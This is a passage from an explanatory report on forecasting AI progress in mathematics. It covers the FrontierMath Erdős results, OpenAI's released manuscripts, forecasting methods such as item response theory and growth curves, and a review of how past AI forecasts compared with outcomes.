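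No experts checked these proposed answers. The automatic check accepted between 80 and 85 per cent of those from the first two models and all of those from the third. If only accepted answers count, the rates are roughly 33, 18 and 18 per cent, so the rate falls only after the first round. Only the first model could search the web and read the whole paper, which may explain part of the fall. Some counterexamples also relied on careless wording. One model refuted a conjecture using a network with a single point, a case the conjecture was probably never meant to include.

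### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. The manuscripts were mostly the work of an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro.

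If all 372 solutions were complete and correct, the success rate would be about 9 per cent. No such rate could be calculated from OpenAI's August announcement, which omitted the number of problems the model failed to solve, so this was an improvement. But OpenAI did not publish the thousands of failures, and the mathematician Andrew Sutherland argued that it should. Without them, nobody can tell whether the solved problems were the easy ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians also suspected the model had posed some of the questions itself. If so, people had not fixed the whole list of problems in advance.

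Checking has been slow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one affected the other two, and revised 14 more. The three withdrawals out of 722 cannot be used to estimate the error rate, because OpenAI found these mistakes itself and outside experts had barely started reading. In late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs. Sutherland expected most of the rest to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

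Readers have also struggled with the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them to him. The Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas was more enthusiastic, saying the release had begun a new era for mathematics. Yang-Hui He summarised the general view as being that the results range from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that are plainly wrong.

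### The hard conjectures after October

Bloom's 68 conjectures provide a partial check on the release because he had published the list a month earlier. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them, many through OpenAI's manuscripts, according to the running tally in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Astra had solved five of those 17 in Epoch AI's attempts. The other 12 were among the 63 it had left unsolved, and were solved within two months. At least five of the 12 must have been among the 56 on which Astra had failed repeatedly.

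Astra's failures therefore showed the limits of Astra but were bad evidence about the next model. A forecast of how long the remaining problems would take, based on Astra's success rate of less than 2 per cent per attempt, would have been far too pessimistic because the method changed. However, the new solutions did not come from a controlled test. OpenAI has not said how many of the 68 problems its model attempted, and nobody has run that model under the benchmark's $300 limit.

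Newer public models have attempted First Proof's third batch of ten problems, whose results appeared in October. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, a system academics built on public models, got nine right and GPT-6 Astra got seven. Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, got three right and declined to answer five. In the second batch, four systems together had passed seven. The problems were new and nobody has shown that the two batches were equally hard, so the scores are uncertain evidence of rapid progress.

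Later scores on FrontierMath Erdős will raise a similar difficulty. Solutions to the 17 conjectures may now enter the training data of new models, so Epoch AI plans to compare models only on conjectures that were still unsolved when their training data ended. For a model trained on data up to November 2026, that would leave about 51. Astra solved none of these, so its score would fall from 3 per cent to zero with no change in its ability. If the next model scores 3 per cent on these 51, it will have done better than Astra, even though Astra scored 3 per cent on the original set.

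## How forecasters estimate the difficulty of what remains

The tests on the Erdős problems recorded not only successes but also failures, which most announcements about AI leave out. To turn such a record into a forecast, forecasters have to estimate how hard the remaining problems are for the method. They do this by rating problems, fitting curves, looking up similar past cases or breaking a goal into parts. Each approach depends on assumptions that early results can't confirm.

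### Fixing the list and counting every attempt

Before testing, the tester chooses a list of problems, a budget for each attempt and a rule for what counts as a solution. The tester then runs the method on every problem, records each attempt, and tries the unsolved problems again when a new model appears. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls such a list a "denominator" for AI's successes. FrontierMath Erdős is one such list.

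The method measures the solve rate and shows whether it is falling, but not why a problem remains unsolved. Some problems may have no solution. AI had solved 10 of the 49 problems in Epoch AI's wider collection of open problems, which accepts only answers that a computer program can check. *About FrontierMath*, the collection's question-and-answer page, says that at least 10 per cent of the problems very likely have no such answer, and that the share is probably below 40 per cent. If so, AI had solved between 23 and 34 per cent of the solvable problems rather than 20 per cent, and 19 to 34 solvable problems were left rather than 39.

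Counts of problems can also be ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős cover 65 problems. Three of the conjectures concern how many colours are needed to paint a plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. There is one conjecture for each possible answer, so a single discovery could settle all three.

Even a published list of problems can change. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the page for the wider collection, has a log of these changes. In March 2026 Epoch AI removed a problem that already had an AI-generated solution, because it decided that no solution would be worth publishing. The decision may have been correct, but removing solved problems for being too minor makes AI look less successful. In June Epoch AI stopped displaying failed attempts. A forecaster should therefore save a dated copy of the list and the results.

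### Rating difficulty independently

If experts rate the difficulty of problems before anyone tests a method on them, a forecaster can compare the solve rates at each level of difficulty. If the method solves a much smaller share of the problems rated as hard, the early successes were probably low-hanging fruit.

Experts can rate problems in several ways:

- **Tiers:** Epoch AI's lowest tier requires that a problem is at least ten years old and that two independent teams have worked on it. A solution in the highest tier would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in mathematics.
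- **Solving time:** Epoch AI also asked how long the most suitable mathematician would need, working full time, for a 50 per cent chance of success. The answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years.
- **Earlier attempts:** The estimated number of mathematicians who had seriously tried a problem ranged from 2–4 to 50–100.
- **Prizes:** Erdős offered $500 for settling conjecture 1, which Astra later disproved. Prizes partly reflect how much someone wants an answer, as well as how hard they think it is.

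These ratings are rough. The collection's announcement, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, says that the tiers measure importance rather than difficulty, and that mathematicians warned their time estimates were "quite possibly, no better than noise".

Forecasters can occasionally use a physical measure of difficulty. *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery* (2009) used size, because large objects are generally easier to find than small ones. It found that the average diameter of newly discovered minor planets fell by about 2.5 per cent a year between 1802 and 2008, halving roughly every 28 years. Newly discovered mammals also got smaller, but the fitted curve explained only 31 per cent of the variation. AI research has no equally simple measure.

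### Why human difficulty can mislead

People may find a problem hard because it takes a lot of reading, calculation or knowledge of several specialised fields, none of which is necessarily hard for a language model. Many experts may also have failed to solve a problem because they all tried similar techniques. In that case, as with the unit distance conjecture, the number of failed attempts is a poor guide to how hard the problem is for a model that can draw on other fields.

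Models can also struggle with tasks that people find easy. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) combined results on how well language models mark short answers. Models did not reliably do worse on the questions where human markers disagreed. They had trouble with children's spelling, for example, even when human markers agreed.

Asking a model to rate the problems doesn't solve this. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models estimated how hard exam questions were for students. The rank correlation with actual difficulty (1 is a perfect match) was only 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models agreed more with one another than with the students' results, so agreement among several models would have given false confidence.

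Measuring difficulty by what current models fail to solve avoids the need for human ratings, but the measurements become outdated. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) used linear probes on the activations of 60 models and recovered human difficulty ratings much better than ratings based on models' performance. When they trained a small model further on mathematics, the signal for human-rated difficulty grew stronger and the signal for model-based difficulty weakened. This is a reason not to rely on an older model's failures, though it doesn't prove that human ratings predict which problems a model will solve.

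### Item response theory

Psychologists developed item response theory for exams, where some questions are harder than others and not everyone answers the same ones. Its input is a table of which systems solved which problems. In the common version, which *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) applies to AI, the chance that a system solves a problem is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability and b is the problem's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50 per cent. The discrimination, a, controls how sharply the chance rises as ability passes b. A program adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together until the formula fits the table as closely as possible.

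Suppose a system has an ability (θ) of 1 and a problem has a difficulty (b) of 2 and a discrimination (a) of 1.5. Then −a(θ − b) is 1.5, exp(1.5) is about 4.48, and P is 1/5.48, or 18 per cent. A later system with an ability of 3 has an 82 per cent chance of solving it. If the discrimination were only 0.15, the same improvement would raise the chance from 46 to 54 per cent. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found roughly tenfold differences in discrimination within each of the eight benchmarks it examined, so a forecaster needs to know a problem's discrimination as well as its difficulty.

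*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar formula to whole benchmarks, and this formula became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The paper estimated that the best models were gaining about 0.55 units of ability a year. If a benchmark's difficulty is 1.1 units above the best model's ability, this trend implies that a model will score 50 per cent on it in about two years.

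### Why unsolved problems have no place on the scale

The formula gives no finite estimate of difficulty for a problem that every system has failed, because a higher difficulty always fits the failures better. Analysts often leave out such problems, as *Rasch Analysis of the Mathematics Self Concept Questionnaire* (2018) does for questionnaire items. They can instead assume in advance that extreme difficulties are unlikely, which produces a finite estimate that depends mostly on the assumption.

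Failures set only a lower limit on a problem's difficulty. Suppose the strongest system has an ability of 3, the problem's discrimination is 1.5, and the system fails ten times. At the 95 per cent confidence level, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 26 per cent, so the difficulty is at least 3.7, but it could be 4 or 40. This limitation is serious because the remaining problems include all those that no system has solved.

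The same problem arises, in a milder form, when only a few models have done well on a benchmark. Ho and colleagues thought this had probably led them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Their list of the hardest benchmarks included FrontierMath Tier 4, which Astra nearly completed nine months later.

A task's estimated difficulty can also change as AI systems change. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) warns that the systems are so few and change so quickly that these estimates may not last long enough to be useful. A better fit doesn't necessarily reveal the cause of progress either. *CurveShift* (2026) examined whether newer AI agents were especially good at hard tasks or whether those tasks were just more sensitive to general ability, and both explanations fit the data almost equally well. The difference matters to forecasters because a special advantage on one set of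 hard tasks might not extend to the next.

### Discovery curves

Ecologists estimate how many species they have not yet found in a forest from how often they have seen the others. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied their methods to fuzzing, in which a program runs software on huge numbers of varied inputs to look for bugs. He counted the different paths that the inputs took through an image-processing library. The method works as follows:

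1. Count the inputs tried, n, and the different paths found, S.
2. Count the paths seen exactly once, f₁, and exactly twice, f₂.
3. Divide f₁ by n to estimate the chance that the next input finds a new path.
4. Add f₁²/(2f₂) to S to estimate how many paths there are in total.

If the fuzzer has reached many paths only once, there are probably many more that it hasn't reached. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had reached 447 of 4,944 paths only once, which implied an expected wait of about 1.5 minutes for a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 such paths remained and the expected wait was 15 minutes. The time since the last discovery would have suggested that new paths were getting easier to find, because it was about 18 minutes at 12 hours and 31 seconds at 24 hours.

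The estimated total was less reliable. The formula gives about 6,370 paths after 12 hours, which is too high, and about 5,200 after 24 hours, which is too low. The fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of a week.

Forecasts also become risky when they extend far beyond the data. Ecologists usually go no further than twice the sample they already have, and *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) gives mathematical reasons why the problem may become harder beyond that point. Even short forecasts can be wrong if the method changes. Ten minutes into Böhme's run, the inputs had covered 70.5 per cent of the program's statements, and the formula predicted 71.7 per cent after 15 minutes. The actual figure was 83.3 per cent, because the fuzzer used what it had found to choose better inputs.

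The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how many Erdős conjectures Astra could solve. It had solved five, two of them once and one of them twice, so the estimated total is 5 + 2²/(2 × 1), or seven. The counts are small and Astra had not tried every conjecture equally often, but this suggests that it could have solved only a few more at similar budgets. The estimate does not apply to the people and other AI systems that soon solved 12 more.

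### Fitting a falling solve rate

Software engineers have a similar problem when they estimate how many faults remain in a program. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) describes the Jelinski–Moranda model of 1972, which assumes that every fault is equally likely to cause a failure. Under this assumption, testers find faults at a rate proportional to the number left, which is the same as a constant solve rate.

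Later models differ on whether the total number of bugs found has a limit. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) lists models of both kinds. In the Goel–Okumoto model, the number found by time t is a(1 − e^(−bt)), which levels off at a. In the Musa–Okumoto model, it is α ln(1 + βt), which grows ever more slowly but without limit.

Suppose an AI method solves 100 problems in its first month and 80 in its second, and nobody knows how many it can eventually solve. Both formulas fit these numbers exactly, one with a = 500 and b = 0.223 and the other with α = 402 and β = 0.283. The table compares their forecasts with one that assumes the method will keep solving 90 problems a month.

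| Total solved after | Same number every month | Levels off | Slows without levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 270 | 244 | 247 |
| 12 months | 1,080 | 466 | 594 |
| 24 months | 2,160 | 498 | 824 |
| 60 months | 5,400 | 500 | 1,160 |

Allowing the pace to fall cuts the one-year forecast roughly in half. But after three months the two slowing curves differ by only three problems, so the early results can't show whether the total solved will approach 500 or go well beyond it. A fixed list helps, because a forecaster who knows it contains 1,000 problems can see that the solve rate fell from 10 to 8.9 per cent between the first and second months.

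On the curve that slows but never levels off, each doubling of total effort eventually adds about the same number of solutions, 278 in this example. Böhme and Falk found a similar pattern in bug hunting in *Fuzzing*. Twice as many machines find the known bugs in half the time, but each additional bug found within the same period may require doubling the number of machines.

A forecaster can set an upper limit on the expected pace of new solutions without choosing a curve. A problem with solve rate r is still unsolved at time t with probability e^(−rt), so it adds re^(−rt) to the expected pace. The amount it adds is greatest when r is 1/t, because problems with higher rates have probably been solved already and those with lower rates are rarely solved. Each problem therefore adds at most 1/(et), so N problems add at most N/(et). For 1,000 problems after 12 months of steady effort, the limit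 is about 31 new solutions a month.

Bishop and Bloomfield derived this limit for software faults in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*. They wrote that the usual reliability models tend to work in the short term but not over periods many times longer than the one the data cover. When they checked the limit on a set of programs with 31 known faults, most of the times to failure were within it. The limit assumes that problems are independent and that the method doesn't improve, so a new AI model could beat it immediately.

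### Fitting growth curves

Benchmark scores often follow an S-curve that levels off at a ceiling. Forecasters fit a curve, usually a logistic curve, to the scores so far and extend it. The logistic curve has three unknowns: the ceiling, the growth rate and the date when growth is fastest.

The curves 100/(1 + e^(5−t)) and 100/(2 + e^(5−t)), where t is time, have ceilings of 100 and 50 per cent respectively.

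| Time | Ceiling of 100 per cent | Ceiling of 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 11.9 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| 8 | 95.3 | 48.8 |

The formulas differ only in that one has a 1 where the other has a 2. At time 0, e⁵ is about 148, so this difference hardly matters. Later, the exponential term shrinks towards zero and the difference determines the final score. On a benchmark of 200 questions, the scores at time 3 would be about 24 and 21 correct answers, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

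Three perfect data points would fix a logistic curve, but *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out that slight noise can lead to very different outcomes. Epidemics provide some practical evidence. *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting* (2020) tested fits on the early part of outbreaks that had already levelled off. The estimates became fairly reliable only when the fitted curve showed the outbreak to be more than half over. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, could not precisely forecast the turning point of epidemics with lockdown measures, even from error-free artificial data.

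A forecaster who knows the ceiling has one fewer unknown to estimate, according to *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021). Scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, but faulty questions or problems a method cannot solve can lower the real ceiling.

Time horizons have no obvious ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted S-curves to METR's data and disputed METR's view that there was no sign of a slowdown. It put the turning point for base models just after the release of o1-preview in September 2024 and projected one for reasoning "in the near future". The S-curve fitted better than METR's exponential, but the paper describes the comparison as not rigorous because its model has more parameters. Horizons were still growing quickly in METR's November 2026 update, which is evidence against an early slowdown but doesn't rule out a later one. A forecaster should show several curves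 with different ceilings, not just the one that fits best.

### Reference classes and base rates

A forecaster can also set aside the details of the present case and ask how similar cases turned out. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed this in 1979 as a remedy for overconfident predictions. The forecaster chooses a reference class, collects the outcomes of all its members, and starts from their distribution. The forecaster then adjusts for whatever is unusual about the present case.

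Kahneman later described how a team he was on in the 1970s underestimated the time it needed to write a school textbook. Its members expected to need about two more years, but they took eight. One of them, an expert on curricula, had made the same optimistic estimate as everyone else without thinking of similar teams. He then recalled that around 40 per cent of those teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years.

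Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a planning method. In 2004 the planned budget for an Edinburgh tram line was £320 million, including about £255 million in basic costs and the rest for contingencies. Based on records of earlier rail projects, planners needed to add 57 per cent to the basic cost, for a total of £400 million, to have an 80 per cent chance of staying within budget. The tram line that opened in 2014 cost about £776 million. The plans had changed by then, but the case shows that an estimate based on past projects can be too low even when it looks pessimistic.

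The method is hardest to apply when people disagree about which cases are similar. Someone forecasting the progress of reasoning models could compare them with hyped technologies, AI booms before 1993 or neural networks since 2012, and each class leaves out something that the others include. The Economist's estimate that six in ten technologies in the trough never recovered would suggest caution, but the years since 2012 would suggest rapid progress.

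The choice of which past methods to count can determine the forecast. Suppose that 3 out of 10 past methods reached their goal within twenty years. If the forecaster counts only the 4 methods that improved automatically with more computing power, and all 3 successes are among them, the base rate rises from 30 to 75 per cent. The smaller class may be more relevant, but it contains only four cases, and the forecaster chose it already knowing which methods had succeeded.

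In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had a similar dispute about how suddenly advanced AI might change the world. Hanson reasoned from earlier accelerations in economic growth, such as those that came with farming and industry. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to improve itself would be too different for those cases to be very informative. No statistical rule can settle this kind of disagreement, because the two sides differ about what causes the outcome. But a forecaster can at least choose the reference classes before looking up the outcomes and report the result for each one.

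### Necessary parts and Amdahl's law

Another approach is to list everything a goal requires and estimate how long each part will take. The total is the time for the slowest part if all the parts can proceed at once, or the sum of the times if they must be done in sequence. Listing the parts can reveal a problem that people overlooked because of an impressive demonstration.

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar argument about computers that do many calculations at once. Suppose that a share p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

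1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a research project takes ten weeks and eight of them are spent on programming, an AI that makes the programming ten times faster shortens the project to 2.8 weeks, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the programming took no time at all, the other two weeks would remain, so the project would be only five times faster. Further progress in programming would then help little, and a forecaster should look at the work done in those two weeks.

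Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same. In 1988 John Gustafson objected that people with faster computers usually take on bigger problems. Researchers whose programming takes almost no time might likewise run experiments they would never have attempted, or reorganise a project so that it needs less of the slow work.

The list of parts may also be wrong. It can include something unnecessary, like Bar-Hillel's universal encyclopedia, or leave something out, as Hinton did with most of a radiologist's job.

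Forecasters can make almost any goal look unlikely by dividing it into many parts and treating them as independent. If three parts each have a 50 per cent chance of being ready by 2030 and are independent, the chance that all three will be ready is only 12.5 per cent. If one breakthrough would supply all three, the chance could be as high as 50 per cent.

### Markers stated in advance

Forecasters can write down beforehand what would change their minds, whatever forecasting method they use. A useful description specifies the problems, the effort allowed, the deadline and the result that would count. That result should be likely if the AI method is still improving and unlikely if it is stalling, or the reverse.

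Some published expectations don't meet this standard. In the editorial board's commentary on the wider collection, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Bloom expected batches of solutions when new models appeared, with long periods of inactivity between them. Litt expected a burst of easy solutions over the next few months and years, followed by a lull. Both forecasts are plausible, but six months without solutions would fit both Bloom's view, in which progress resumes, and a lasting stall. The mathematician Dan Romik gave a deadline, expecting at least one dramatic new result from AI within a year. He thought any breakthrough proofs would be fairly short and mostly produce counterexamples or rare mathematical objects.

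The 51 conjectures of FrontierMath Erdős that were still unsolved in late October 2026 could provide a more precise marker of whether progress is continuing. A full run of the benchmark with Astra cost roughly $20,000, according to Epoch AI, so repeating it is affordable. If the next major model got one attempt at each of the 51 under the same rules, a forecaster who thinks progress is continuing might expect each attempt to have a 10 per cent chance of success, while one who thinks it has stalled might expect 1 per cent.

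| Conjectures solved | Chance if progress continues | Chance if it has stalled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 per cent | 60 per cent |
| One or two | 10 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Three or more | 90 per cent | 1.5 per cent |

Three or more solutions would be strong evidence of continuing progress, and none would be strong evidence of a stall. One or two would favour a stall only weakly, and the forecasters should agree on that in advance too. The exact chances hold only if solving one conjecture doesn't make solving another more likely.

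Progress may also be stalling if successive models solve fewer of the remaining problems with the same budget, if each new solution costs more even after prices fall, or if new models succeed only on problems that older ones already solved some of the time. Solutions to problems that an earlier model repeatedly failed to solve would suggest the opposite, especially if nobody had added help or money. A forecaster should check several of these signs, because any one could result from a faulty test or an unusually good run.

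People also need to agree in advance on which successes would count for less. When Epoch AI announced its wider collection, it listed several, including solutions that relied heavily on human ideas, an overlooked paper or a huge conventional computer search. It said it wanted to reduce concerns about changing the standard later.

Even this didn't settle every case. One problem asked for a polynomial with a particular kind of symmetry, and Epoch AI had rated a solution as a major advance. When a team solved it with AI's help in August 2026, Epoch AI credited the humans because nobody could clearly separate the contributions. In September it introduced the label "human + AI" for such cases and relabelled several problems. A forecast that AI would solve a "major advance" problem by a certain date could therefore have been right or wrong depending on how much human help it allowed.

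The table lists the main error that each method helps to prevent and the main way it can still go wrong.

| Method | Error it guards against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list and full count of attempts | Judging a method by its announced successes | Some problems may be unsolvable |
| Independent difficulty ratings | Calling problems easy because AI solved them | Human and machine difficulty differ |
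| Item response theory | Treating easy and hard tests as equal | It cannot place problems that no system has solved |
| Discovery and reliability curves | Assuming that the early pace will last | They miss changes in the method |
| Growth curves with several ceilings | Treating early growth as endless | Early data fit very different ceilings |
| Reference classes | Treating the present case as unique | People disagree about which cases are similar |
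| Necessary parts | Overlooking the slowest part of the work | A new method may not need every part |
| Markers stated in advance | Changing the standard after seeing the results | Vague wording leaves room for dispute |

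## How past AI forecasts turned out

Every forecast that put human-level AI in 2012 or earlier was too early. Since 2021, forecasts of AI test scores have more often been too low than too high, and AI reached some scores years sooner than forecast. Some forecasts of practical use have been too optimistic and others too pessimistic.

### Collected predictions of human-level AI

Two researchers at the Singularity Institute collected 257 predictions about AI from literature dating back to the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied the 95 that gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50 per cent chance, or the median answer in a survey of experts. If a prediction was only for partial AI or superintelligent AI, he used its date unchanged.

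The most common prediction was that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 fell in that range, as did 13 of the 33 they counted as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the data did not support a popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save their own lives.

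Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts predicted AI no better than non-experts. They thought this was because people learn to make good judgements when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody gets that feedback about a machine that doesn't exist yet.

Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion about experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016) pointed this out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and both men accepted the correction. The column they had used recorded how a person reached a prediction, not whether the person was an expert. Its "Expert authority" category covered experts who relied on intuition and also, it seems, non-experts who relied on experts. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both of the groups being compared.

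Armstrong also sorted the predictions by the predictor's field. Among people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities), 54 per cent of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead. The figure was 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everyone else. He thought the clustering persisted in every group except the last, though the data were very sparse.

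AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a cleaned version of the collection. The editors removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person, leaving 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, so the kind of expert seems to matter. The cleaned set is still not a fair sample of opinion. According to Muehlhauser, about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

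Some of these people later revised their dates. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would begin designing ever better machines in 1978. By 1970, eight years later, he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, sixteen years after his earlier date.

In 2012, though, the only predictions in the collection known to be wrong were those whose dates had passed, because a prediction can't be shown to be too late until human-level AI exists. The 15 failures therefore show that some people extrapolated too far, not that the typical prediction was too early. Surveys included more cautious people, such as the 42 per cent of computer scientists in the 1972 survey who correctly expected to wait more than fifty years.

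### Steinhardt's contest

Forecasts of test scores are easier to judge fairly, because the results come soon and can be higher or lower than expected. In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. He asked forecasters to predict the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark.

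*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first forecasts with the results. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the best score in 2021 was 6.9 per cent. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent a year later, and the result was 50.3 per cent. They had not expected a score around that level until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even their 2025 forecast surprisingly high. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1 per cent and the result was 68 per cent. Their forecast was also slightly too low for a test of video understanding, but it was too high for the fourth benchmark, which uses images altered to fool the model.

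Google published the 50.3 per cent result on the day the forecasts came due. Until then the best score had been about 7 per cent, so if the contest had ended a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been too high. When scores move in jumps, a single announcement can determine whether a one-year forecast looks accurate. But timing doesn't explain the whole error. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, for a MATH forecast for 2026, and the group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3 per cent even by then.

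Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the following year. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he reported that accuracy on MATH had reached 69.6 per cent, slightly below the middle of his forecast range, and that accuracy on MMLU was somewhat above the middle of his range for that benchmark. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters again greatly underestimated accuracy on MMLU.

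He had also listed the improvements he expected to produce the gains. Most of them happened, although he had forgotten that developers would train larger models on more data. His success suggests that forecasters can correct this kind of caution after seeing it fail, but two forecasts are limited evidence.

### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people a wider range of questions. Some participants were experts on subjects such as AI and climate change, and others were superforecasters, who have unusually good records on geopolitical questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute wrote *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

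AI experts gave probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 per cent to the scores that AI went on to achieve on MATH, MMLU and a test of reading long texts. Superforecasters gave 9, 7 and 20 per cent. The experts put the chance of AI achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6 per cent, and the superforecasters put it at 2.3 per cent. AI achieved that score in July 2025. The four errors were not independent, because all four results came from better language models, and anyone who underestimated that improvement would have been wrong each time.

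The participants were not generally pessimistic about technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air by a factor of at least 30. Across the 38 questions, the typical individual participant was less accurate than a simple extension of the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

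Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In November and December 2025 it asked them to forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That score means it solved five of only 15 problems. A reader pointed out that earlier models had together already solved three, though none had solved more than one.

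AI nearly reached another of the panel's forecasts within weeks. The record for METR's 80 per cent time horizon was 1.5 hours. In a survey in April and May 2026, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

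Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored the forecasts he had made as a member of the panel. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32 per cent of the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel expected. By September 2026 the best score had reached 94 per cent.

Todd blames his assumption that the faster progress since 2024 would partly slow to the older rate, and his habit of measuring gains in percentage points rather than multiples. He now thinks that, at low scores, going from 2 to 4 per cent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20, so a forecaster who counts points will underestimate the smaller gain.

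### A survey of AI enthusiasts

Not everyone underestimated the scores. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its followers to forecast 2025. Most of the 421 respondents had worked on or studied AI, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table gives results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

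| Measure | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning engineering (human reference = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
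| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents were almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, SWE-bench Verified. Faulty problems in that test may explain the overestimate. OpenAI's later audit implies that about 16 per cent of the problems were faulty, which would put the practical ceiling below the forecast of 88 per cent. Epoch AI doubted that errors had capped the score, since models had between them solved 87 per cent of the problems, although some models may have memorised the fixes.

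Their largest proportional miss was on public concern, which they overestimated more than threefold. They also underestimated revenue by almost half, only partly because the survey had given them an outdated starting figure. Many of them assumed that revenue would at most triple. From the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, tripling would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

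### AI 2027 and the company forecasts

The best-known recent forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over programming and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It divides the actual pace of progress on each measure by the pace in the scenario, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

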